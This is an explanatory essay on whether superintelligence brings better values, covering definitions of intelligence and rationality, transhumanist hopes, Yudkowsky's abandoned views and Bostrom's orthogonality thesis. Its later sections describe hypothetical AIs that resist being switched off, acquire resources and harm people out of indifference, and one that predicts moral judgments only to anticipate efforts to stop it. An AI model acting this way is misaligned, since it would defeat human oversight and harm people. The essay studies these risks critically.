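# Superintelligence as hyper-rationality: does greater intelligence bring better values?

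## What is meant by intelligence, rationality and values

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every cognitive task. Writers who look forward to such minds have often pictured them as human reason extended far beyond its present limits, and some have expected better reasoning to bring better values. They may be right, or greater intelligence may only make a mind better at getting whatever it already wants. In that case, a mind with a cruel or pointless aim would keep that aim and pursue it more successfully.

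The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives a version of a case that John Rawls made famous in 1971, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Suppose she plans the count superbly, dividing the lawns into plots and devising a check on her own errors. Her aim still looks worthless. More intelligence would presumably help her finish sooner. Would it also make her see that the counting was not worth doing, and if she saw that, would she stop? People who answer differently are often using "intelligent", "rational" and "values" in different senses.

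### Intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system, whether human, animal or machine. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. So they extracted the essential features of well-known definitions of human intelligence and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists this definition alongside many alternatives, including Schank's, which defines intelligence as getting better over time. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) pairs it with Pei Wang's, which stresses adapting to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources.

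Legg and Hutter also expressed their informal definition as a formula, which scores an agent by its expected performance across possible environments and gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Later writers have accepted the informal definition more readily than the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weighting. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) keep the informal idea, which they call "optimization power", but object that the formula covers only the pursuit of rewards, whereas an agent might have goals about the state of the world.

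How the measure treats goals matters more for the question about values. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat, so they steer it with food. Legg and Hutter likewise steer machines with rewards. The goal therefore comes from outside the agent, and the score measures how well the agent attains it, regardless of whether it was worth attaining.

In everyday usage, "intelligence" has much more positive associations than this. Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological studies in which laypeople associate intelligence with being careful, efficient and socially competent, and think of intelligent people as less likely to be dishonest or unreliable. Anyone who brings these associations to the word "superintelligence" is already inclined to assume that it will be good.

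### Rationality

Rationality is distinct from intelligence, even in people. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, people most commonly answer 95 percent. The chance is about 2 percent, because the test flags about 50 healthy people for every true case. Stanovich puts the correlation of IQ with avoiding lazy shortcuts in reasoning at 0.20 to 0.30, and with having the right mental tools, such as probability, at 0.25 to 0.35. These correlations are real but modest, so many intelligent people can still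 reason badly.

The disease problem tests epistemic rationality, which is skill at forming accurate beliefs from evidence. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich says the two are connected because actions that fulfil our goals have to be based on beliefs that fit the world. They can still compete for time, and the website Intelligence Explosion's *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* mentions people who would get more of what they want if they studied rationality less and worked on their social skills.

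Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons for and against the goals themselves, if there are such reasons. Three smokers can illustrate how it differs from rationality in beliefs and in the choice of means (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) entry uses a simpler version). The first wants health more than anything and knows what cigarettes do, but smokes out of habit. His beliefs are accurate, so the fault lies in his choice of means. The second also wants health above all, but has persuaded himself, against the evidence, that smoking protects his lungs. Smoking makes sense given that belief, and the fault lies in how he came to hold it. The third estimates the risks correctly, enjoys smoking, and does not care what happens to him after the age of sixty. There is no error in his beliefs or his choice of means. If he is making a mistake, it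 is about what to care about, which would be a failure of substantive rationality alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last kind should be called rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) entry gives the example of gambling one's life savings on a horse race. The gambler's attitudes may fit together without contradiction, yet we call the gamble irrational, apparently because there are strong reasons against it. T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, among others, would use the word "rational" only for whether attitudes fit together. They accept that people ought to respond to reasons but deny that failing to do so is in itself irrational, so part of the dispute may be about labels. The view that instrumental rationality is the whole of rationality in action matters more, because it suggests that it is not always rational to be moral, as Way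 (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental*.

The same ambiguity affects "hyper-rationality", meaning rational capacity far beyond any human's. If the term covers only beliefs and the choice of means, a hyper-rational grass-counter involves no contradiction. If it also covers the choice of ends, and there are reasons against spending a life counting grass, then a hyper-rational mind would by definition not do so. But that definition would not settle whether a superintelligence must be hyper-rational in the fuller sense. Bostrom (2012) avoids this ambiguity in *The Superintelligent Will* by discussing intelligence instead, which he defines roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chooses this concept because it is the most relevant one for working out what a powerful system would do, whether or not its conduct deserves to be called rational.

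### The expected-utility rule

Decision theorists have a standard formula for instrumental rationality. It uses a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers that outcome more. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. The agent should choose the action with the highest total.

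In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

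Better reasoning can improve both P and the list of actions in this decision without changing U. Suppose the walker studies the sky more carefully and correctly concludes that the chance of rain is only 0.3. Leaving the umbrella now gives 0.7 × 10 = 7, which makes it the better choice. A more inventive walker might also think of a light raincoat that folds into a pocket. If that is worth 8 in any weather, it beats both of the original options.

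Suppose the chance of rain is again 0.6, but U changes. In the encyclopedia's second set of numbers, U is 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of preference is the same as before, but this walker minds getting wet less, relative to the other outcomes. Taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The two walkers agree about the weather and have the same options, yet under the rule the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it at home. The rule doesn't determine which of them has the right attitude to rain. The same arithmetic would work for someone who valued counting blades of grass instead of staying dry.

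The rule takes U as given, so following it does not by itself revise U, though some other kind of thinking might. The formula is the same whatever U measures, but there is more than one reading of U. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure the agent's preferences, which can be generous or selfish. Broome takes it to measure how good the outcomes objectively are. On his reading, an agent could be wrong about U much as one can be wrong about the weather, and learning more might correct the error.

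Not everyone accepts the rule as an account of all rational preference. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), from the same encyclopedia, calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot be readily compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Goals and values

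The walker wants the umbrella only because it keeps the rain off, so taking it is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its instrumental goals routinely as it gets new information. The mathematician might take up botany, then fundraising, then university politics, all to serve the count, and an observer might wrongly suppose that her interests had broadened. So even a large change in what an agent is trying to do need not be a change in its final goals. In people, a change in final goals is even harder to identify because, as Bostrom suggests, we often do not know precisely what our final goals are. His orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, does not cover instrumental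 goals.

"Values" can mean whatever an agent cares about, good or bad, or it can mean the standards, correct or mistaken, by which we judge what the agent cares about. The *Instrumental Rationality* entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his beliefs and desires perfectly. On a desire-based theory, he ought to press it, because what he ought to do depends on what he most wants. On a value-based theory, it depends on what is worth wanting, so presumably he ought not to. Everyone can agree about what moves the madman, but calling his values bad applies a standard, and where that standard comes from is a further question. Moral realists answer that it comes from moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.

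### Three claims about greater intelligence

Under these definitions, the expectation that smarter minds will have better values combines three claims. A person could accept any one of them and doubt the others.

The achievement claim is that a more intelligent agent achieves more of its goals. This is close to true by definition if intelligence is what Legg and Hutter say it is. But if intelligence is what IQ tests measure, the claim is empirical, and Stanovich's correlations are a reason to expect exceptions.

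The knowledge claim is that a more intelligent agent also knows more about what is good. This can be true only if there is something to know, or at least some standard by which one moral belief can be more accurate than another. Even if the claim is true, the agent may not act on what it knows. For example, the mathematician could write an excellent treatise on the good life and still go back to the lawn each morning.

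The motivation claim is that a more intelligent agent cares more about what is good and acts accordingly. Philosophers disagree about how far this goes beyond the knowledge claim. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call reflection about what to do practical in two senses, because it is about action and it directly moves people to act. If moral reflection reliably works that way, an agent that knows what is good may also come to care about it. Motivational internalists make the stronger claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required is necessarily motivated to do it. In the other direction, many people are kind without being able to say much about ethics, so caring about what is good does not seem to require much theory.

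Claims about an agent's achievement, ethical knowledge and motivation need different evidence. A successful plan is evidence about achievement. Good answers to ethical questions are evidence about knowledge, but they provide little evidence about motivation. To assess motivation, one would want to see what the agent does when acting well means giving something up.

Calling a change in values an improvement requires a standard. Suppose that the mathematician becomes more intelligent, loses interest in grass and takes up famine relief. This is a loss by her old aim, since the count will never be finished, but a gain by her new one. Most of us side with the new aim, but we are then using a standard of our own, and it needs a defence. One possible standard is her idealised values, those she would hold after better information and clearer reflection. However, the grass-counter was already supposed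 to be fully informed. According to the *Well-Being* entry, some people will conclude that if she really is informed and has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. By contrast, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* entry describes a grass-counter who accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless. On its account, a desire can survive every criticism from fact and logic and still be irrational.

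## Superintelligence in transhumanist thought

Many of the writers who have hoped that greater intelligence would bring better values have been transhumanists. Transhumanism is a loosely defined movement whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing, poor memory and limited intelligence. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) traces its roots to secular humanism. Humanists hoped to improve people through education and culture, and transhumanists want to add technologies that act directly on the body and brain. They hope that people will eventually become posthuman, with far greater capacities than present humans have. They also regularly write about the possibility of superintelligent machines.

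### Trust in reason

The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes (2010) argues in his essay series *Problems of Transhumanism* that transhumanists inherited their faith in reason from the Enlightenment. He quotes the historian Dorinda Outram, who describes the Enlightenment as a desire to guide human affairs by rationality instead of faith, superstition or revelation, together with a belief that reason could change society and free people from custom. The Transhumanist FAQ of 2003 similarly defines transhumanism by the aim of improving the human condition through "applied reason", and adds that people can use rational means to improve themselves as well as the world around them.

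Transhumanists see reason as both a tool for improvement and one of the things to improve. *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an essay critical of the movement, describes transhumanists as wanting to radically enhance certain capacities, above all rationality. The philosopher Susan Levin has attacked this priority.

Max More, then president of the Extropy Institute, set out this trust in reason in detail in *The Extropian Principles* (1998). "Extropy" is his word for a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and includes rational thinking among his seven principles. Extropians, he writes, readily admit error and accept no person, institution or book as a final authority. He thinks feelings can carry useful information but also need checking, because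 he regards them as unconscious information processing of uncertain accuracy. He is confident that science can gradually overcome the biases of the human mind and senses and discover the world as it really is.

Most of this concerns epistemic rationality. More also wants people to become morally better, and he thinks understanding helps. He says evolution left us with urges that sometimes push us into hostility and domination, and that we can try to overcome them through self-awareness and respect for others. But he lists moral, intellectual and physical improvement together as things to work at, and does not claim that intellectual improvement brings moral improvement. His case for benevolence is partly that it is more stable and enjoyable than meanness, and that other people are more likely to return it. These seem decent reasons for someone living among equals, but a mind with nothing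 to gain from anyone's goodwill could ignore the point about others returning it.

More also separated intelligence from values in his 1990 definition of transhumanism. He defined it as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, "guided by life-promoting principles and values". In this definition, values guide the growth of intelligence, and More does not say that this growth will produce them.

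### The limits of human thought

Bostrom gives a reason to think a cleverer mind might discover values we have missed. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophies, ambitions or societies, and we may similarly be unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would think and care about. Bostrom compares this limit to our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. He does not mean that posthuman ideas would be logically impossible to express in our language.

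Philosophers have not reached solid, generally accepted answers to many of the traditional big questions, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because "we are not smart enough". If he is right, a more capable mind might resolve some disagreements about ethics.

Bostrom offers this only as a possibility, and there are other explanations for the lack of progress. Some of the questions may be confused. Others may have no answer that holds for everyone, in which case two superintelligences could agree on every fact and still disagree about how to live. The comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that there are things we cannot understand, but it does not show whether moral truths are among them.

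Bostrom's argument need not depend on moral realism. He uses a theory of David Lewis's to point out that our present dispositions might already commit us to values we cannot yet appreciate. He also accepts that greater capacity might not lead to growth. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, he says, they might have become "rigid old grumps", or they might have reached levels of maturity that we can barely imagine. He concludes only that there is a serious possibility of something precious beyond the human range, and that this is a reason to explore.

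He also treats intellect as one limitation among several. People lack energy and willpower, and they struggle to shape their characters to fit their own ideals. Many smokers want to quit but cannot. They may not need a better argument against cigarettes, and the same may be true of someone who already knows that he ought to be kinder. Transhumanists who want to improve emotion and self-control propose a different remedy from those who want to raise intelligence.

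### What transhumanists hoped superintelligence would bring

In the same year, Bostrom expressed the hope for better moral knowledge in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a superintelligence would surpass us at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant that where ethical questions have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would reach them more accurately. It would also be better at predicting which policies lead to which results, so even people who doubt that there are moral truths could learn from it about what to do.

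A superintelligence would change how we make decisions. If we were unsure how to evaluate some possible future, we could ask the superintelligence to estimate how we would have evaluated it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and greater intelligence. We could also ask it to work out what we meant by a badly worded request.

All of this supports the knowledge claim, provided ethics has answers of the right kind. It does not support the motivation claim, and Bostrom says so in the same paper. The designers would have to choose the machine's original motivations. Its top goal could be to serve humanity, or its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it could turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Such a machine's skill at ethics would not protect us, because it might predict our considered moral judgments perfectly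 and use them only to guess what we would do to stop it. The plan to consult a superintelligence about ethics also assumes that it wants to give us honest answers.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects technology to transform human life decisively around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes evolution as a movement towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. In his account, technology continues this movement, so superintelligence would increase love and beauty along with intellect. He notes that religious traditions ascribe these same qualities to God without limit. In *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) remarks that although most transhumanists are atheists, their belief in the transcendent power of intelligence generates new theologies.

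Kurzweil's claim is about the direction of history, and even if he is right about the past, the pattern may not extend to machines. Humans are intelligent and capable of love, but our ancestors' lives as social animals who raised helpless children may explain our love better than our intelligence does. A machine with a different origin could be intelligent without being capable of love. Evolution also produced parasites and the urges towards domination that More wants us to overcome.

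In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, a manifesto of July 2026, the philosopher David Pearce takes a much darker view of evolution. He observes that most sentient beings die young, of starvation or predation, and hopes that technology will abolish suffering throughout the living world. He distinguishes digital AI, which he calls a "zombie" because he believes it has no experiences, from what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, which would belong to our descendants, conscious organic minds with rewritten genes and computer chips in their brains. He describes them as "hypersocial" and "supersentient", so understanding and feeling are part of what he means by superintelligence. On his account, a system that outperformed every scientist but had no idea what pain was like would lack a large part of intelligence.

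Someone might expect such a mind to be kind because if I felt your headache as I feel my own, I would have the same reason to relieve it. But it is possible to understand a feeling without sharing it. A skilled torturer knows a good deal about fear without sharing his victim's fear, and only sharing it would give him a motive to stop. Pearce's definition may also leave the problem unsolved. If "superintelligence" includes deep fellow feeling by definition, then any superintelligence will have it, but a machine without it might still be able to outwit us.

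Pearce himself no longer expects his superminds to understand everything that others feel. He predicts that they will choose "invincible super-ignorance" of suffering, because he thinks that understanding it deeply would drive anyone insane. He gives his own case as an example: he urgently wants to prevent cluster headaches but does not wish to understand empathically what they are like. His concern for the sufferers does not depend on sharing their experience, which suggests that even on his own view, deeper understanding and greater kindness need not go together.

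### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, at first expected a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs the argument he had accepted in 1997. He is critical of his younger self, and warns that he does not trust his memory of the argument and cannot bear to reread his old writing.

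The argument began with the question whether life has any meaning. The young Yudkowsky did not know. But if it has none, he reasoned, then every outcome has a utility of zero, and that possibility cannot affect any decision. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$EU(a) = p \, U(a \mid \text{meaning}) + (1-p) \times 0$$

The second term is zero whatever we do, so only the first can make one action better than another. We should therefore act as if life has meaning. Humans have argued for centuries about what that meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for us, and we need a superintelligence to solve it. Bostrom suggests that we may have failed to settle the big questions because we lack the brainpower. The young Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion with far more confidence and built a plan on it.

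He argued that anyone who feared a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must be saying either that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do or that there is no right thing to do. If it is right, the superintelligence would be acting correctly, surprising as that may be. If there is no right thing to do, nothing is wrong either, so building the superintelligence could not be wrong.

The older Yudkowsky finds more mistakes in this argument than he can count. One is that he had treated utility as a kind of substance that a meaningful life contains and a meaningless one lacks. If every outcome in a meaningless universe had a utility of 100 instead of zero, each action's total would rise by (1 − *p*) × 100, and the ranking of actions would stay the same. Correcting this mistake would not have undermined his conclusion, however, since the cancellation works with either number.

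His more serious mistake was about the word "should". He had thought of it as an abstract power to compel, "so that clearly any mind that derived a should would be bound by it". He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever logic could compel an arbitrary mind would be what humans mean by "right". He later came to think this assumption was false. Without it, his reply to the worried person leaves out a third possibility, that wiping out humanity is wrong and the superintelligence does it anyway.

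The economist Caplan (2016), responding to Yudkowsky's case that AI is dangerous, quoted a later summary of Yudkowsky's position that AIs are "not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Caplan found some of the wording too full of jargon to assess, but he agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. By 2001 he was recommending that people design AI to be friendly, but only as a precaution. He was still unsure whether a superintelligence could fill its part of the universe with paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he finally abandoned his old view while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that, without any thought or intention, forced a certain outcome and whatever earlier events would lead to it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection.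 The fictional effect gave him a third example of something that restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called all three optimisation processes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to see a mind as having a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes, which are the P and U of the expected-utility rule. He realised that the same machinery with a different utility function would steer the future somewhere else. He then concluded that the AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have destroyed humanity for no purpose, turning everything it could reach into computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably, a machine that had not yet determined what matters would collect whatever might be useful for any goal.

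Yudkowsky's example makes it easy to imagine great steering power without good values, and anyone who claims that this is impossible has to say what would prevent it. But describing a mind as a model plus a utility function already leaves out any capacity to judge the utility function. Yudkowsky notices that talk of the wisdom needed to judge between goals does not translate into the language of optimisation, and he takes this as a sign that such talk had misled him. Someone who thinks that there are reasons for and against final goals could answer that the translation has lost something, and that some minds may do more than optimise.

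Transhumanists who stopped expecting superintelligence to be automatically benevolent remained interested in it. Bostrom later stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, and he and Yudkowsky became two of the main sources of the argument against expecting intelligence alone to produce kindness. Both still hoped for a great deal from a superintelligence that starts with the right goals. In his 2003 paper on AI ethics, Bostrom finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not at least help us solve, and he favours building one as soon as possible, though with great care. Transhumanists therefore do not all believe that greater intelligence brings greater kindness.

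### Hughes on reason and rule by a superior mind

Hughes objects that most of these writers, like other transhumanists, argue for reason as if reason could justify itself. He cites Less Wrong, a website for people who want to reason better, where Yudkowsky was a leading contributor. Its definitions of rationality cover accurate beliefs and success in achieving whatever one values. Hughes asks why we should want accurate beliefs and where the values come from. Any argument for reason needs some premise about what is good, even if only that it is good to be able to achieve one's goals. A person who puts tradition or faith first can reject that premise without making a mistake in logic.

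He compares reason to a house built in mid-air. People who rely on faith and dogma live in ramshackle huts, while followers of the Enlightenment live in elegant buildings with glass floors. Neither has foundations, and the glass floors only make this easier to see.

Hughes also cites Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who could not make decisions after brain damage cut the ties between emotion and decision-making. These studies are evidence about human brains, and a machine without emotions might decide easily, but it would still need some way to rank outcomes. If Hughes is right about reason, a superintelligence could work out the consequences of its starting values with extraordinary skill and still never find an argument for those values that did not already assume some of them.

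More, by contrast, insists on an explicit commitment to reason as a core part of transhumanism. In *Introduction to Rationality and Risk*, he rejects the claim that reason is just another form of faith, but he has a better answer to Hughes than this denial. In 1998 he wrote that no single principle can be the source or standard of truth, and *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) presents his principles as a conjectural framework and invites readers to reject or revise each of them. So he claims no foundation that Hughes could undermine, and he keeps his commitments as long as they survive criticism. This seems a good way to treat factual beliefs, which experiments can disprove. It is less clear what would count as a failed test of a final goal, and if the test relies on some other value, Hughes can question that value too.

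Hughes wants transhumanists to defend their first principles openly as choices. He praises Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, for coming close to this. Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, had argued that there is wisdom in our repugnance at some new technologies. De Grey asked in reply what could be more repugnant than sickness, ageing and death. He appealed to a feeling his opponents shared instead of trying to prove them irrational. Hughes admits he at first thought this conceded too much.

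Another essay from Hughes's *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010) describes how Enlightenment thinkers disagreed about who should rule. John Stuart Mill defended liberty partly by arguing that individuals generally know best how to pursue their own interests. Others put their hopes in enlightened despots such as Frederick II of Prussia and Joseph II of Austria, who abolished serfdom and promoted religious toleration or limited the power of the Church. Voltaire thought it better to be ruled by a single lion than by 200 of his fellow rats.

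Hughes sees the same division among transhumanists. Most defend individual rights and democracy, but in World Transhumanist Association surveys in 2005 and 2007, a third of members did not agree that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political order. Bostrom argued for a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order, to prevent catastrophes. He said it could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Hughes reads Yudkowsky as going further by wanting humanity to hand its affairs to an AI that would work out what people really want. This reading is open to dispute, since an AI that people build to serve their own deeper wishes is not obviously a despot, but Hughes thinks despots have always described themselves in roughly those terms.

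Michael Anissimov, another transhumanist whom Hughes quotes, replies that power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons and that designers could build an AI entirely without selfish motives. If they succeeded, the AI would be a safer ruler than Frederick. But its safety would come from the motives the designers gave it, and if they failed, its greater intelligence would only make it more dangerous.

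If the designers do succeed and the superintelligence knows our interests better than we do, Mill's argument as Hughes presents it loses much of its force, because it depends on our knowing best. More's objection to technocracy has a similar weakness. He says that no group of experts can understand and control a society made up of individuals like themselves, but a superintelligence would not be like us. More also rejects coercion even for a person's own good, because compulsion weakens the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. On that view, a superintelligence could be right about what is good for someone and still act badly by imposing it. A liberal and an admirer of enlightened despotism could therefore disagree about whether the same machine's values were better than ours.

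Hughes hopes that cognitive enhancement and helpful AI will make ordinary citizens better at understanding and pursuing their own interests, which would strengthen democracy. He also admits he would be tempted by enlightened despotism if he became convinced it was the only way forward. A response in The New Atlantis calls him a lukewarm defender of liberal democracy.

### Freeing reason from the human animal

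In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale proposes "unbinding our rationality from the constraints of animality". He rejects the idea that reason must be either a human possession to enhance or a human prejudice to give up, and he compares his position with two others. Transhumanists want to modify our species and expand its powers while keeping much of the older humanist picture of the self. Critical posthumanists, such as Rosi Braidotti, want to break down the divisions between mind and body or human and animal, and they distrust the claim that reason is universal. Wolfendale agrees that writers have often passed off the habits of European men as universal reason, but he wants to keep reason itself.

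Wolfendale explains this through a history of information processing. A plant's roots branch towards water without representing the soil. More complex animals combine information from several drives into a picture of their surroundings, and some can choose between possible actions. But evolution fitted these abilities to particular problems. He argues that language removes this restriction, because there is no limit in principle to what may follow from a sentence or to the tasks it may be relevant to. He gives the example of weight and mass. We evolved to judge how heavy things are on Earth, but the concept of mass, which physicists define by its relation to force and acceleration, lets us reason about objects in places where our feeling for weight would mislead us.

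Nobody can visualise a 200-dimensional shape, but a student can calculate that the longest diagonal of a 200-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is √200, or about 14.1, using a public method that other people invented and can check. Our inability to picture something is therefore weak evidence that we cannot reason about it, which matters for Bostrom's argument about human limits. Perhaps philosophy needs better shared concepts more than larger brains, although a superintelligence might be better at inventing such concepts.

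Wolfendale sees rationality as a set of shared norms and practices that our species happens to carry out. He takes from Kant the idea that to be a thinking subject is to be responsible for whether one's thoughts are correct, and he sees no reason why beings with entirely different bodies could not take on this responsibility. A machine that steered the future with great skill but took no such responsibility would not be rational in this sense, however intelligent it was by Legg and Hutter's measure. Hughes calls reason a tool that cannot generate its own commands. Wolfendale gives it more authority, since he thinks its norms are autonomous even though natural processes implement them. But he does not predict that beings who live by those norms will be kind. He suggests that they might carry out the revaluation of all values that Nietzsche called for, and he does not say which values they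 would keep.

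## The argument that intelligence can serve any goal

Yudkowsky gave up his early hope once he pictured a mind as a planner with a replaceable utility function. Bostrom turned much the same picture into a general claim, and his orthogonality thesis is now the standard statement of that claim. If he is right, the motivation claim cannot hold for every possible mind, because a mind of any intelligence might still not care about what is good.

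Many people seem to assume otherwise. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes nine pre-registered studies, with 3,895 participants in all, in which people took a machine's intelligence as a sign that it was morally competent and morally motivated. The researchers find this worrying because it affects how much people trust the machine.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He calls these "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, so moving along one axis does not change an agent's position on the other. More or less any level of intelligence could therefore, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal.

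The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, since it would lack the memory to store them. It may also need some processing power to connect a goal with its decisions, and without that connection it would hardly count as having the goal. Another exception is a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, since it might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these exceptions as minor, and they are minor for the present question, because the worry is about very intelligent minds with bad or pointless aims, which can be very simple. His examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi indefinitely.

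The thesis is about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, not rationality, so it is compatible with Derek Parfit's view that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Someone with that indifference could still be excellent at planning. But the thesis is not true by definition. A mind might need certain goals to become good at every kind of planning, and then some combinations of intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph would be impossible.

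Bostrom thinks we find the thesis surprising partly because we have met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He cites Yudkowsky's observation that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and presumably never considered whether such an alien would. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind because the cleverest people he knows are kind may also be wrongly assuming that a nonhuman mind would share a human trait.

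### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, a machine in Bostrom's 2003 paper whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its utility rises with every extra paperclip, so no number is enough. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of matter it could use, they occupy land that could hold factories, and they might try to switch it off.

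The paperclip goal is useful in the argument because hardly anyone thinks it is worth pursuing for its own sake, so nobody can suppose that the machine's skill comes from the worth of its aim. The argument does not require that a company will build exactly this machine, and the harm does not depend on paperclips. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with many different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine that calculates the digits of pi has a reason to stay in existence and to acquire computers and energy, because each of these helps it calculate more digits. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, therefore conclude that a powerful machine could destroy humanity out of indifference.

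An example with three plans separates the effect of greater intelligence from the effect of a different goal. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and zero means no change.

| Plan | Paperclips | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −50 |
| C | 5 | 80 |

A weak planner whose only goal is to make paperclips finds and carries out plan A. A stronger planner with the same goal searches further and finds plan B, which yields ten times as many paperclips and does serious harm. An equally strong planner that maximises welfare finds plan C. The two strong planners differ only in their goals. The paperclip planner may well have found plan C too, but it ranks that plan last because it yields the fewest paperclips.

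A little concern for people would not be enough to change the result. Suppose a planner counts welfare as well, with weight *w*:

$$U = \text{paperclips} + w \times \text{welfare}$$

Plan B then scores 100 − 50*w* and plan C scores 5 + 80*w*, so C scores higher only if *w* is greater than 95/130, or about 0.73. With a weight of 0.5, a strong planner prefers B by 75 to 45. A weak planner with the same weight would have chosen plan A, the only one it could think of, and harmed nobody. Greater ability can therefore make a previously harmless flaw in an agent's goals harmful.

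These numbers are invented, and with different numbers the best plan for paperclips might be good for people too. The example also assumes that the stronger planner keeps the weaker one's goal. Someone who thinks intelligence improves goals will reject that assumption, so the example explains the thesis without proving it.

### Possible, buildable or likely

The claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule out such a mind. A stronger version is that people could build one. The strongest is that if people build a superintelligence, it will probably have bad goals.

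The differences matter because a mind may be possible but extremely unlikely. There could be a chess grandmaster who always tries to lose. He would need as much skill as any other grandmaster, since it takes skill to force a strong opponent to win. But such a player is very unlikely, because people become grandmasters by trying to win. Similarly, a superintelligence with a monstrous goal might be possible even if every realistic way of producing one also produced decent goals.

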